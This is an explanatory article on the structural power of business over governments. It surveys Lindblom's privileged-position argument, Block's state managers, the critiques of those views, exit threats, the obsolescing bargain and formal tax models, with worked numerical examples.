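# The structural power of business over governments

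## How governments come to depend on private firms

The structural power of business is the influence that firms and investors have on public policy because governments depend on their economic decisions. Political scientists distinguish it from lobbying, donations and other deliberate attempts to influence officials. The idea took its present form in the 1970s, when Marxist theorists of the state and the American theorists of democracy Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom reached similar conclusions from very different starting points. Scholars have argued ever since about how much policy it explains.

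### Who decides on investment

In a market economy, private owners and managers decide whether to build a factory, where to put it, what technology to use and how many people to hire. Governments make few of these decisions, though they care about all of them. *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (2016), a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, makes the basic argument that businesses have the final decision on where capital goes, so politicians have to pay attention to what they decide.

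A government can tax a firm, forbid it to dump waste in a river, set a minimum wage and fine it for breaking the rules, but outside wartime it can seldom order a private owner to invest. Officials who want a new plant therefore offer inducements. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business*, an essay on Lindblom's work, lists the usual ones as subsidies, tax breaks, infrastructure, schools, export promotion, tariffs against foreign competitors and support for research.

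Blokland's example is the car factory that Tesla built at Grünheide in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people. Tesla planned to start with 12,000 employees, equal to about 1% of the state's 1.1 million or so people in work. Other German states wanted the factory too. It needed new zoning plans, permits, access roads, a water supply in the driest region of the country and a new railway station two kilometres from the old one. Brandenburg's Social Democratic premier and economy minister spent an evening with Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, and the minister tweeted photographs he had taken of the site. When the minister mentioned that Musk had promised to respect German labour law, one commenter asked why the promise had been necessary.

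Brandenburg badly wanted Tesla's investment but still applied its permit rules. At the start of 2022 Tesla lacked a final building permit because environmental tests and the review of residents' objections had to be completed first. The factory opened that March, eight months after production was originally due to start.

### Four channels

A private investment decision constrains officials only if its effects reach them, and the most familiar way this happens is through employment and votes. In *How does business power operate?*, Babic, Huijzer and colleagues (2022) explain that a firm has power over its employees because it can dismiss them, and employees have power over a government because they can vote it out. A government that displeases a large employer therefore risks layoffs and then angry voters, even if the employer never speaks to a minister. This pressure is weaker when many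 of the employees cannot vote in that government's elections. Blokland cites an estimate that at least a third of the Grünheide workforce would have to commute from Poland, and those workers have no vote in Brandenburg.

Governments also depend on private firms for tax revenue. Government spending averages around 40% of GDP across the rich countries of the OECD (Barnes, Cournède and Hanmer, 2025, *Assessing government spending in OECD countries and searching for savings*). Most of the money comes from taxes on wages, profits and sales, which shrink when private activity shrinks. The sociologist Fred Block made this dependence central to a 1977 essay, reprinted in *Revising state theory* (Block, 1987). He argues that the people who run a state, whatever their ideology, need a reasonable level of economic activity to finance the state and to keep public support, which falls when unemployment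 rises and goods run short. A slump tends to cut tax receipts just as more voters want help.

Governments that spend more than they collect must borrow the difference, which makes them depend on lenders. Lenders expect to be repaid from future tax receipts, so if they foresee a slump, or a policy they think will cause one, they ask for higher interest or lend less. Many of them live abroad and employ nobody in the country. Block includes international bankers and currency speculators among the people whose views of a country's prospects limit its government. He calls the sum of these views "business confidence", meaning investors' general expectation that investment will be profitable. The price of government debt can change within a day, long before anyone loses a job.

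The last channel, which Block's account does not include, is the state's dependence on the goods and services it buys. Public procurement averages 13% of GDP in OECD countries, according to the programme of the OECD's *2025 Global Public Procurement Forum* (2025). Compared with the 40% figure for public spending, that is about a third of the total, though the two averages may cover different countries and years. Hospitals need drugs and tax offices need software, so a supplier who stops delivering hurts the government directly, before any effect on elections or tax revenue. But the government has leverage as a large customer, and a builder who relies on public contracts may be more dependent than the ministry that hires it. Suppliers have the stronger position when officials cannot replace them in time.

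Block argues that investors as a body hold a veto over policy, because governments depend on investment for tax revenue, borrowing and public support, and a failure to invest can ruin them. In his account, investors hold this veto without meeting, agreeing or intending anything political. He calls campaign money and lobbying the "icing on the cake". He reasons from the position of the people involved, and illustrates the argument with a scenario drawn from several left-of-centre governments, including Salvador Allende's in Chile. He does not estimate how large a fall in investment a government can survive. If officials can sometimes ignore the threat of such a fall, investors have considerably less power than the word "veto" suggests.

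### Structural and instrumental power

Structural power is the influence that firms and investors have on policy because governments depend on their economic decisions, whether or not they act politically. Instrumental power is the influence they gain through political action such as lobbying, donations, personal access or campaigns.

A firm can have structural power over a government's decision without saying anything about it. Suppose a town council proposes a levy on industrial water use, and the town's only large employer is a cannery. The councillors work out how its closure would affect local jobs and the town's budget, and they drop the levy out of fear. The cannery's owner has said nothing and may never have heard of the proposal.

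In a second hypothetical town with the same levy, the cannery is much smaller and nobody expects it to close. Its owner gets the council to drop the levy by using instrumental power, which here means hiring a lobbyist, buying newspaper advertisements against the levy and paying for two councillors' re-election campaigns.

We cannot tell from the outcome which kind of power was at work, because it is the same in both towns. If each owner had stayed out of politics, the levy would still have failed in the cannery town but probably would have passed in the second town.

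The word "structural" refers to the source of the limits on a government. A chapter in the *Selected Works of Michael Wallerstein* explains the Marxist view that these limits come from the economic system and so bind whichever party wins the election, whether socialist or conservative.

Real cases usually combine lobbying with structural power. A manager who tells the mayor that the plant might close is lobbying, but the mayor listens because the firm could close the plant. Babic and colleagues argue that lobbying would give business little leverage if firms could not also dismiss workers, move abroad or sway voters through the media. Their evidence is a single Dutch case. Four multinationals, Shell, Unilever, Philips and AkzoNobel, lobbied for years against a tax on dividends, and in 2017 a new coalition promised to abolish it, at a cost of almost €2 billion and despite overwhelming public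 opposition. The government dropped the plan in 2018. Babic and colleagues attribute the reversal to a combination of changes, including the news that Unilever could not move its headquarters.

In *Structural power in comparative political economy*, the political scientist Tasha Fairfield distinguishes the two kinds of power more sharply. She argues that either can shape policy when it is strong, and that business gets its way more widely and consistently when both are strong. She adds that elections can counteract them, and popular mobilization can do so even more. Separating the two kinds of power in practice is a further problem for researchers.

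### Pluralism and its revision

For much of the twentieth century, most American political scientists did not need the distinction because they were pluralists, who held that public policy results from competition and bargaining among many interest groups, none of which dominates. Dahl and Lindblom set out an influential version of this view in *Politics, Economics and Welfare* (1953). They called the resulting system "polyarchy" to distinguish it from the ideal of rule by the people.

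Pluralists held that influence was unequal but that different elites prevailed on different issues. *Neo-Pluralism* (Manley, 1983), a critique based on Marxist class analysis, sets out their original position fairly. In their view, inequalities do not accumulate, because most people have some political resource and no single resource, including money, confers excessive power. A group that feels strongly enough can make itself heard. Pluralists also thought this was a good way to run a country. Blokland explains that they believed each group brings its own knowledge and values to a decision, and that when officials neglect an interest, somebody will soon organize to defend it.

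On this view, a chamber of commerce is a competitor like a trade union or a farmers' association, and a researcher measures its power by counting how many of its disputes it wins. The cannery town would not appear in this count because no group lobbied and there was no dispute.

In 1976 Dahl and Lindblom reissued their book with a long new introduction that retracted much of this. Pierson (2015), in *Goodbye to Pluralism?*, quotes two admissions from it. The one less damaging to pluralism is that wealth and income can buy influence, so an unequal distribution of them produces unequal influence over government. This makes the competition for influence unfair, but redistribution, which Dahl and Lindblom now favoured, would make it fairer without replacing the pluralist model.

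Dahl and Lindblom also admitted that they had been wrong to see business as playing "the same interest-group role as other groups", when its role was "qualitatively different" and much more powerful. They called this the privileged position of business. It became a central theme of Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977), which argues that officials defer to business because their own success depends on the functions it performs. This second admission is much harder for pluralists to accept, because a town council that depends on a cannery would still drop a levy the cannery opposed even if all donations were capped and all lobbyists banned.

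Manley traces Dahl and Lindblom's change of mind to the record of American government in those years: Vietnam, Watergate, inflation, unemployment and deepening inequality. They complained that the system had stayed "sluggish and feckless" on poverty, racial inequality and health care after decades of practice. Manley objected that they gave business a special place without working it into their theory, which was still built on independent groups, and that they continued to explain the survival of private enterprise by what Americans believed. The first objection seems right for 1976, and much of the later work on structural power is an attempt to supply the missing mechanism.

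The revision mattered partly because two of pluralism's founders wrote it. Marxists had long argued that capital limits the state, and pluralists could dismiss that as Marxist doctrine. It was harder to dismiss a similar claim from within their own school. Other pluralists resisted the revision, and David Vogel was especially critical of Lindblom's structuralism, according to the Duck of Minerva blog post *The Structural Power of Business*.

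### What remains in dispute

Whether business has structural power at all is still unsettled. Pierson reports that most studies of American politics find little effect of donations or lobbying on votes in Congress, and he thinks the researchers looked in the wrong places. That is a reasonable reply to studies that tested only instrumental power. It is a weaker reply to Mark Smith's study, which Pierson also cites. Smith found that a united business community was not particularly likely to win on issues that reached the political agenda, yet a government that depended on business ought to yield when all of business wants the same thing. Perhaps the proposals business feared most never reached the agenda, but that would need evidence.

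Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, examined 16 affluent democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that low business investment was associated with reductions in the corporate tax burden, more strongly during economic crises. Governments' dependence on private investment would produce this pattern, but so would a belief among governments that tax cuts help a weak economy.

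Business often loses, and any account of its power also has to explain why. Culpepper (2017), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, says that earlier scholars struggled to reconcile these losses with the state's supposed dependence on business. He proposes treating the dependence as mutual, with firms also needing states and the balance favouring some companies and some governments over others. The question then becomes which firms have power over which governments, and under what conditions they lose it.

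Theorists disagree about whether businesses must intend to influence a government to have power over it. Block thought they need not, since investors who each look after their own profits can together paralyse a government. Yet a common definition, which Babic and colleagues adopt, makes power the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. The cannery's owner changed the council's decision without knowing the council had one to make. Some theorists would call that power, while others would call it only a fact about the town's economy that happens to benefit him.

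## Lindblom's argument that business has a privileged position

Dahl and Lindblom wrote in 1976 that business was more than an interest group, but they left most of the explanation for later. Lindblom developed it the next year in *Politics and Markets*, which compares capitalist, communist and mixed economies and won a book award from the American Political Science Association. The chapter on the privileged position of business is fewer than 20 pages long, but it drew much of the criticism of the book.

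### Three premises and a conclusion

As Blokland reconstructs it from the book, the argument has four steps:

1. Businesses perform public functions. Their decisions largely settle how many people have jobs and how fast living standards rise.
2. Governments have to induce businesses to perform these functions, because they cannot order them to.
3. Voters judge officials by the results. High unemployment, inflation or a slump can bring down a government.
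4. Officials therefore defer to business. Nobody has to bribe, dupe or pressure them, and they do not have to admire businessmen. They only have to understand what their own jobs require.

Lindblom wrote that businesses get a great deal from government but not everything they want, and that recession or stagnation follows when they do not get enough. In his view, officials and managers can quarrel over particular policies, but neither side seriously questions private property or the other's leading role.

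### Tesla in Brandenburg

Tesla's car factory at Grünheide, which Blokland uses to illustrate Lindblom's argument, fits the three premises well. Brandenburg's economy minister, Jörg Steinbach, said the state now had a unique chance to catch up with Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, two of the richest states in Germany. He was counting on one private company to achieve much of what a regional development policy is meant to achieve.

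The inducements were expensive. Moving the railway station alone cost €50 million. An independent expert called this spending a disguised subsidy that Brandenburg should have reported to the European Union, but the state government denied this. The authorities also had to find about 1.5 million cubic metres of water a year for the factory's first phase, roughly what a city of 40,000 people uses.

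The best evidence for the third premise comes from Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, which also wanted the factory but did not get it. After the talks with Tesla failed, the state's premier, Manuela Schwesig, said she had taken no part in them. A former economy minister from the rival Christian Democrats insisted that she had. Politicians have little reason to argue about who was responsible for losing a factory unless they expect voters to care.

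The conclusion fits this case less well, because Tesla did put pressure on officials. It complained in a paper to the higher administrative court for Berlin and Brandenburg that German planning rules were at odds with the urgency of climate change, and Musk grumbled to *Der Spiegel* about the growing number of rules. So we cannot tell from this case how much Brandenburg would have done for an investor who kept quiet. Brandenburg's deference also did not extend to the permit rules, as the factory's late opening showed.

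### The market as prison

In his 1982 article "The Market as Prison", Lindblom returned to the argument, claiming that a market system punishes reform automatically through ordinary business decisions. If a government gives every worker two more weeks of paid holiday, for example, a bakery chain might postpone opening two shops because they would no longer be profitable. A furniture maker might buy a machine instead of hiring, and a foreign firm choosing between two countries might pick the other one. These managers are not protesting, and some may have voted for the government. If enough firms react this way, unemployment rises, voters blame the people in office, and legislators become more reluctant to pass further reforms.

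"Punishes" is a metaphor, since nobody in the example intends to hurt the government. Theorists still dispute whether an unintended effect counts as power. The prisoners implied by Lindblom's title are the policymakers, who are legally free to pass the reform but expect the government to suffer if they do.

The 1982 version avoids one weakness of the book. In 1977 Lindblom relied heavily on managers' discretion, pointing out that consumers can refuse a product but have no say in where a firm makes it, what technology it uses or how it pays its executives. An economist could reply that fierce competition leaves managers with few real choices. The bakery example still holds in that case, because even a chain with no discretion would have to close shops that lose money. But the argument requires a large response from firms, and a reform that costs them next to nothing will not close many shops.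 Later theorists built formal models to work out when the expected loss of investment is enough to deter a government.

### Block's state managers

Fred Block described nearly the same mechanism in 1977, but he was arguing with other Marxists. Some thought capitalists controlled the state directly. Others thought the state had some independence but that a class-conscious group of capitalists would intervene if it acted against capitalist interests. Block rejected both accounts because he doubted that capitalists know what capitalism as a whole needs. Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, a 2020 reprint of his essay with a new epilogue, describes a division of labour in which capitalists look after their own profits, while "state managers", the people who run the government, have to keep the economic and political order going because their jobs depend on it.

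State managers watch business confidence, which Block thinks is a crude guide. Investors ask whether taxes will rise, whether workers are under control and whether the economy will grow. Their confidence falls when people mobilize politically, and it recovers when somebody restores order, however brutally. It also falls at the prospect of reforms that would help capitalism in the long run, if they mean higher taxes or more regulation now.

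Block then had to explain why the state grew so much in the twentieth century if investors can veto any large extension of it. He attributes the growth partly to pressure from workers, who demanded schools, shorter hours and public health measures, and partly to the failure of the veto during major wars, depressions and postwar reconstruction. In a major war the government controls capital flows, military orders keep the factories busy, and a firm that held back investment would look unpatriotic. In a depression investment is already so low that officials have little left to lose, while voters are demanding a recovery. Popular upheaval is not on Block's list of exceptional periods, but it gives officials a reason to use the freedom that such a period offers. Once the economy recovers, firms again have investment to withhold, and officials give up some of the reforms while keeping the ones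 most useful to business.

Block's main example is Franklin Roosevelt, who took the United States off the gold standard and chose a friend and neighbour, Henry Morgenthau, to run the Treasury instead of the usual financier. In normal times, Block says, leaving gold would have set off massive capital flight. But in 1933 investors still regarded the United States as a safe haven and were not ready to move their money to less stable countries. Its status as a safe haven was separate from the depression, and a small country in the same slump might not have had it.

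In the epilogue, Block suggested that the Covid-19 slump could give a Democratic president a similar opportunity. In April 2022, Blokland wrote that Joe Biden had tried to introduce elements of a European welfare state but had found too little support, even in his own party. This does not refute Block, who had raised only a possibility, but Blokland describes opposition within the president's party, while Block's theory is about investors.

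### Where the liberal and Marxist versions differ

Lindblom and Block agree that the mechanism needs no plot. Block calls conspiracies to bring down a left-wing government "basically superfluous".

Block and Lindblom disagree about class. Block explains policy through the relationship between capitalists, workers and state managers, and argues that class conflict pushes the state to expand. Lindblom describes two groups of leaders, in government and in business, who must cooperate whether they like each other or not. Manley complains that Lindblom and Dahl called for major structural reforms while denying that class has special importance, and that they expected to achieve those reforms in small steps. Lindblom did move some way towards his radical critics. In his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, he said the discipline should stop marginalizing their model,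 though he did not think it superior.

Block and Lindblom also disagree about the remedy. Block's essay is partly a warning to socialists who hope to use the existing state for gradual reform. He argues that a government that persists with its programme after investors lose confidence must either back down or quickly take over private firms, and that its voters are usually unprepared for takeovers. Dahl and Lindblom wrote in 1976 that the question of who controls firms comes before the question of who owns them. Lindblom hoped that markets could work without private enterprise, and he had some sympathy for Yugoslavia's worker-run firms. In July 1978, a democratic socialist reviewer in The New York Review of Books took this as a hint of a programme, but he noted that an advocate of liberal democracy in Yugoslavia would probably end up in jail.

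Lindblom's 1982 argument makes it harder to hope that changing who owns businesses would end the government's dependence on them. If the punishment for laws that reduce profits comes from the market itself, a worker-owned bakery would also drop the shops that a new law had made unprofitable. The dependence would end only if the new owners were willing to invest at a loss or if somebody else paid them to.

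### Does government need business so much?

Robert Hessen edited *Does Big Business Rule America?* (1981), a volume of critical commentaries on Lindblom's book. In his introduction, quoted in part in the libertarian blog Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4161* (2023), he accuses Lindblom of seeing nothing wrong with the loss of economic freedom so long as a democracy carries it out. Hessen is attacking what might follow from the first premise. If we call a firm's investment a public function, politicians may claim the right to decide it. But Lindblom always dismissed central planning because he thought planners know too little, and his premise requires only that private decisions have public effects. Hessen could accept that and still want to leave the decisions in private hands.

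David Vogel's objections are more specific. In *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987), he argues that Lindblom exaggerates how much the economy depends on investment decisions. He cites a report in *The Economist* that companies with 20 or fewer employees created two-thirds of new American jobs between 1968 and 1976. No firm of that size can frighten a governor as Tesla could. This is evidence against the power of individual large companies, but it weakens Lindblom's 1982 argument much less, because a law that leads 100,000 small employers each to hire one fewer person gives the government the same problem as one large company cancelling 100,000 jobs.

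Vogel also says that businessmen are not the only people who need inducements to do their jobs. Cedric Sandford made a similar point about Britain in his 1979 review of the book, where he thought that unions controlled output and employment about as much as business did. Lindblom had already answered that if union power caused Britain's stagnation, which he thought hard to establish, it only showed that a market economy needs business to have far more influence than anyone else. Blokland believes events proved Lindblom right, since British union membership fell from 13 million in 1979 to 6.4 million in 2021. I doubt this decline settles how strong the unions were in 1979. A better reply to Vogel and Sandford is that a strike takes organization and costs the strikers their wages, whereas investors can hold back individually and often save money by doing so.

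Vogel's remaining objection is that politicians have more ways to influence business than Lindblom allows. Lindblom himself proposed one at the end of his book. He observed that defence contractors accept close government control in return for assured profits, and suggested that the government might buy control over other firms in the same way. McNaugher (1980) compared this proposal with the Pentagon's experience in *Business and Bureaucracy*, a RAND paper written for a series of critiques of Lindblom. He agreed that the armed services supervise contractors closely, with staffs that amount to a second management, but many contractors accept this because they have no other customer. Firms with civilian buyers can leave, and some had, although McNaugher cites RAND research attributing this mainly to falling demand after the Vietnam war. When the Atomic Energy Commission offered firms assured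 profits to build experimental nuclear plants, only a few accepted, and without much enthusiasm.

McNaugher meant this as a criticism of Lindblom's remedy, and it is a good one, but it also supports Lindblom's second premise. The Pentagon can most easily control firms that have nowhere else to sell, and it would have to pay heavily for the same control over firms with other customers.

The third premise has fewer opponents. Vogel himself cites research on how economic performance affects incumbents' chances of re-election. But McNaugher shows that the premise applies poorly to permanent officials. In the early 1970s David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, told the armed services to set a strict cost for each new weapon and give up some performance if necessary. The services complied at first, but added expensive improvements as the weapons neared production. McNaugher calls such resistance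 a bureaucratic veto and complains that Lindblom overlooked it. When a reform fails because the civil service will not carry it out, an observer who expects to find business power could easily blame investors instead.

### The Catch-22 objection

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who otherwise praised the book, compared Lindblom's description of business to Catch-22, because democracy suffers when business gets its way and the economy suffers when it does not. Lindblom could answer that this is the dilemma he set out to describe, and that a country that relies on private investment may have to choose between the two harms.

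Wildavsky's complaint is stronger as a point about evidence. Lindblom said that recession or stagnation follows when business does not get "enough". If the economy grows after a government passes a reform, he can say that business already had enough, and if it shrinks, that business did not. His answer about British unions has the same weakness, because he could count stagnation as support for his theory but did not say what would have counted against it. To avoid this problem, a defender of Lindblom has to predict which policies officials will refuse to adopt, or how far investment will fall if they adopt them.

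### Regulation that business failed to stop

If Lindblom is right, officials in peacetime should seldom impose costly rules that business opposes. That is hard to reconcile with American politics around 1970. Vogel (1983), in *The Power of Business in America*, cites a count showing that Congress passed as many consumer protection laws between 1965 and 1970 as in the previous 75 years. Business initiated only a handful of them. By 1977 even the Conference Board, a business research group, reported a drastic drop in the oil industry's influence.

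Vogel thinks business influence was probably at its lowest in the recession of 1974–75, soon after the Arab oil embargo and Richard Nixon's resignation. This timing is a problem for Lindblom, because his argument implies that officials should be most anxious to please investors when jobs are disappearing. Swank's finding that governments cut the corporate tax burden more readily in crises fits that expectation. Block's exception for depressions might cover 1974–75, but only if we extend it to ordinary recessions, and then we could use it to explain away almost any defeat for business.

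Lindblom's defenders have several replies. He never claimed that business always wins, and in 1977 he thought government had been slowly gaining power relative to business for decades. The car industry also won repeated delays in the enforcement of emissions and fuel-economy standards, even after these became law. A third reply, which I find more convincing, is that a product safety law does not change private ownership or the distribution of wealth. McNaugher points out that consumers pay for compliance through higher prices, and a firm that can pass on the cost of a rule has little reason to stop investing because of it.

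This reply defends the theory by limiting business's privileged position to a few basic questions and to costs that business cannot pass on. Everything else would be ordinary interest-group politics. Vogel goes further and argues that the interest-group framework is adequate for all of these issues.

Businesses also disagree with one another, so an official who is afraid of losing investment still has to decide whose investment matters more. Vogel cites a book on how the Clean Air Act became a multibillion-dollar bailout for producers of high-sulphur coal, which did not benefit every other coal company. When large firms voted on their position on labour law reform in the late 1970s, General Electric and DuPont were in the minority. Lindblom granted that businesses disagree about many things but thought they were close to unanimous on what he called the "grand issues", such as private enterprise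 and the autonomy of the corporation. He may be right, but most of what a legislature does in a normal year concerns smaller questions.

Firms did not act as if their position was secure. In the second half of the 1970s they set up lobbying offices, and more than 100 organizations worked together to defeat a bill on picketing at building sites. Firms may have lobbied to remind officials that government already depended on business, but it is hard to explain why they spent so much on this if officials defer without any pressure, as Lindblom concluded.

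### What citizens want

Lindblom also suggests in *Politics and Markets* that business shapes what voters want, a claim readers often confuse with his argument about the privileged position. He noticed that voters in rich democracies rarely demand income redistribution, central planning or democratic control of companies, and he suspected that business was part of the reason. Companies pay for advertising, teaching materials and political campaigns, and their view of the economy also reaches people indirectly through news stories and conversation. This influence seldom has to change anyone's mind, because it mostly confirms what people learned as children. If business does shape what voters want, elections control business only through preferences that business helped create. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books calls this "circularity". Lindblom presented it as a possibility that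 needed more research.

Lindblom's claims about investment and persuasion can be true or false separately. A government whose voters detested big business would still lose jobs if investors left, so business could hold its full privileged position without persuading voters. Companies might also win over voters in a country whose government could easily replace their investment. Evidence against one claim therefore may not count against the other. In the early 1970s, public hostility made credibility a major worry for American executives. This counts against the claim about persuasion, but it has no bearing on whether a fall in investment would have cost a president his job.

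Mobil, the oil company, responded to the book with a large advertisement in *The New York Times* in February 1978. According to Blokland, who interviewed Lindblom 20 years later, Mobil ignored the book's arguments and said it was worrying that a Yale professor held such views. Lindblom asked the newspaper for space to reply, but the editors told him he would have to buy an advertisement too, which he could not afford. Mobil could reach readers in a way that he could not, although we do not know how many it persuaded.

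## When a threat to leave is credible

Lindblom and Block both assumed that investors can hold back their money or take it elsewhere, and that officials know this. But some investors can do so far more easily than others, and a government has little reason to give way to a firm that would lose more by leaving than by staying.

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Albert Hirschman (1978) writes that people who are unhappy with an organization can complain while remaining a member or customer, which he calls voice, or leave, which he calls exit. A firm uses voice when it lobbies against a tax and exit when it closes its factory because of the tax. An exit threat is the stated or merely understood possibility that a firm or investor will move, close or stop investing if a government adopts a policy.

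### An eighteenth-century idea

The idea that owners restrain governments by being able to leave is two centuries older than Lindblom's book. Hirschman finds it in Adam Smith, who argued that land is easier to tax than capital because a landowner cannot hide his land or carry it abroad. An owner of capital can do both, and if a heavy tax drives him away, the work his capital supported ends. Montesquieu saw hope in the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send wealth abroad without shipping coins. He thought rulers would have to govern more wisely once they could no longer seize a trader's fortune at will.

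Montesquieu was thinking of exit as a restraint on arbitrary kings. Hirschman observed that in his own day capital often left countries whose governments wanted to tax the excessive privileges of the rich or share the gains of growth more equally. He concluded that exit had become "a serious menace" because it made capitalism less able to reform itself. Exit restrains governments in both cases, so whether it does good or harm depends on the policy it prevents.

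### Ways of leaving

A firm relocates when it closes an operation and reopens it somewhere else. It disinvests when it takes money out of an existing operation, either by selling the operation or by no longer replacing worn-out machines. A firm can also keep its existing operations but refuse to invest any more, so that the next plant goes to another country or is never built.

Hirschman's examples include multinationals that move subsidiaries out of countries they consider unsafe and international banks that refuse to renew loans to a country. He thought the main threat came from a country's own citizens, especially the wealthy, who send their money abroad when politics at home alarms them.

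Relocation gets the most attention, but it is usually the firm's most expensive option. A firm that declines to make a new investment loses only the difference between the profit it gives up and what it can earn with the money elsewhere, and outsiders may never learn that it had considered the country.

### What makes the threat credible

The strength of an owner's threat to leave depends on whether the asset can be moved, how much of its cost is sunk, whether there is a good alternative site and whether the loss would matter to the government. A copper mine has to stay where the ore is, while a software company in rented offices can move within months if its programmers are willing to go. Sunk costs are money that the owner cannot recover by selling or moving, such as the cost of digging a tunnel or training local staff. The alternative site has to be nearly as profitable after taxes and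 transport costs. Even an owner who is certain to leave has little influence if unemployment is low and another firm wants the building.

Hirschman thought capital flight was a much weaker weapon in the largest and most powerful countries, because owners there feel they have nowhere else to go. He expected them to rely on voice instead, trying to shape public opinion and policy, and he also expected more reform in those countries. If he is right, this helps explain why American firms lobbied so heavily in the late 1970s. Hirschman admitted that his model did not deal well with an important group of small countries.

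Officials have to guess how serious a threat is, because the firm knows better than they do what moving would cost. Even managers who would never move their firm therefore have a reason to hint that they might. In the dispute over the dividend tax, the Dutch government retreated after changes that included the news that Unilever could not move its headquarters.

### How much tax an owner will pay to stay

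Suppose a plant earns 12 a year at home before a new tax and could earn 10 a year abroad, but moving it would cost 15 once. The owner discounts future money at 10% a year, so the moving cost is equivalent to paying 1.5 every year forever. Moving would therefore leave him with 10 minus 1.5, or 8.5 a year. He will stay as long as the tax is no more than 3.5 a year, since he then keeps at least 8.5 at home.

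Now suppose nobody has built the plant yet, and it would cost the same to build in either country. With nothing to move, the owner compares 12 minus the tax with 10, and builds abroad if the tax is more than 2.

The difference of 1.5 comes entirely from the moving cost. An owner who has already built is bluffing if he threatens to leave over a tax of 3, because he would have 9 a year if he stayed and only 8.5 if he left. The government should believe the same threat from an owner who has not built yet.

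The figure of 3.5 also assumes that the plant lasts forever. If it will wear out in ten years wherever it stands, the owner has only ten years to recover the 15, so he will move it only if the tax exceeds about 4.4. But when the plant wears out, he will build its replacement abroad if the tax is above 2. A finance minister who sets the tax at 4 may therefore see no plant close during his time in office and conclude that the tax is harmless, but a successor will lose the plant.

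### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon made this shift in power part of a theory of multinational companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, call it the best-known model of relations between multinationals and host governments. The first agreement favours the company because it has not yet committed its money. Once the company has built, it cannot easily move its assets, so the government can impose new conditions. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain because the original terms go out of date.

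This can also become a problem for the government if investors foresee it. In the plant example, an investor who expects to pay 3.5 a year once he has built will go abroad, even if the minister sincerely promises to charge only 2. A tax of 3.5 a year for ever costs him 35 in today's money, and he is willing to pay at most 20. Because he does not believe the promise, the government would have to give him 15 at the start to make up the difference. This is a good reason for governments to offer investors land, roads and cash grants in advance, since a later government cannot easily take them back.

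A government can also limit its own future choices by signing a treaty. Nearly 2,700 international investment agreements protect foreign investment against the policies of host countries, according to *Economics of International Investment Agreements* (Horn and Tangerås, 2021). In the paper's model, a treaty that requires compensation for some kinds of regulation and exempts others can, under certain conditions, prevent both underinvestment and excessive regulation. A company with treaty rights keeps some of the bargaining power it would otherwise lose once it has built, but this power comes from law rather than from the ability to leave.

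Vernon's idea concerned natural resources, as Eden (2000) notes, and fits manufacturing less well. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) concluded that power may shift to the host government where technology is mature and the plant is not closely tied to the company's operations elsewhere. In industries with changing technology and growing global integration, the bargain goes out of date very slowly, and the company may even gain power over time.

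The likely reason is that such a company has to keep investing. A government that seizes a mine still has the ore, but one that seizes a factory making a single component to designs the parent company revises every year may soon be left with outdated machines. Before each new round of investment, the owner can also refuse any tax above 2 again, just as it could before it first built.

### A tax that does not reduce investment

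The plant's owner faced a flat annual tax, but a government can choose other kinds of tax. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to test the claim that every government under capitalism must protect the essential interests of the owners of productive wealth. They found that the claim is false once policies are in place and investors expect them to last. With the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment.

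The government can achieve this by taxing the profits that owners take out and exempting the profits they invest. Suppose the tax rate is 20% and an owner has 100 of profit, which he can invest to receive 110 next year. If he takes the 100 out now, he pays 20 in tax and keeps 80, so investing it costs him only 80. If he invests it and takes out the 110 next year, he pays 22 in tax and keeps 88. He earns 10% on his 80, the same return as with no tax, because the government has in effect put up a fifth of the investment and taken a fifth of the proceeds.

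The calculation changes if he expects the rate to rise to 40% by next year. Investing still costs him 80, because he deducts the outlay at the old rate, but he will keep only 66 of the 110, so he would do better to take the money out now. This illustrates Przeworski and Wallerstein's dynamic result that a policy can reduce investment while investors are anticipating it, even if it does not do so once it is in force.

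| Tax rate now | Expected rate next year | Cost to the owner | What he keeps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80 | 88 | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | 60 | 66 | 10% |
| 20% | 40% | 80 | 66 | −17.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 60 | 88 | 46.7% |

Democratic governments find it hard to avoid a delay between proposing a tax rise and imposing it, because parties announce their tax plans before elections and parliaments debate them for months. A government could raise the tax rate overnight, but investors might then expect it to do so again.

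The static result answers only part of Lindblom's argument. His 1982 article was about reforms that make investment less profitable before any tax, such as two extra weeks of paid holiday. If the holiday means that 100 invested returns only 105, an owner who can deduct his outlay pays 80 and gets back 84. His return is still only 5%, so a bakery chain might postpone its new shops. Instead of requiring the holiday, the government could tax the profits that the chain's owners take out and pay the money to the workers, which would leave the shops as profitable as before. So in a static sense, Lindblom's mechanism limits a government's methods of redistributing income more than the amount it can redistribute.

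In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (1995), Wallerstein and Przeworski extended the model to capital that can move abroad. With the same numbers, an owner who wants to invest abroad must first take his 100 out and pay 20 in tax. If he invests the remaining 80 at 10% and pays no tax on the return, he ends up with 88, the same as at home. But if he expects the domestic rate to rise to 40%, he can keep 66 at home or 88 abroad. Mobility therefore makes capital harder to tax only when investors expect taxes to rise. Wallerstein and Przeworski concluded that mobility did not convincingly explain the fall in tax rates over the previous 15 years.

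The argument depends on governments using the right taxes, which is not always easy. A foreign company that has not yet made a profit in the country has nothing to deduct the cost of its first factory from. To offer it the same terms, the government would have to pay it 20 in cash for every 100 it invested.

Swank found that low investment was linked to lower corporate taxes, which suggests that governments did not rely on such a tax. He also found that low investment led to cuts in personal income taxes during economic stress. Wage earners pay those taxes too, so these cuts look more like an attempt to revive a weak economy than a concession to investors.

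### Reciprocal dependence

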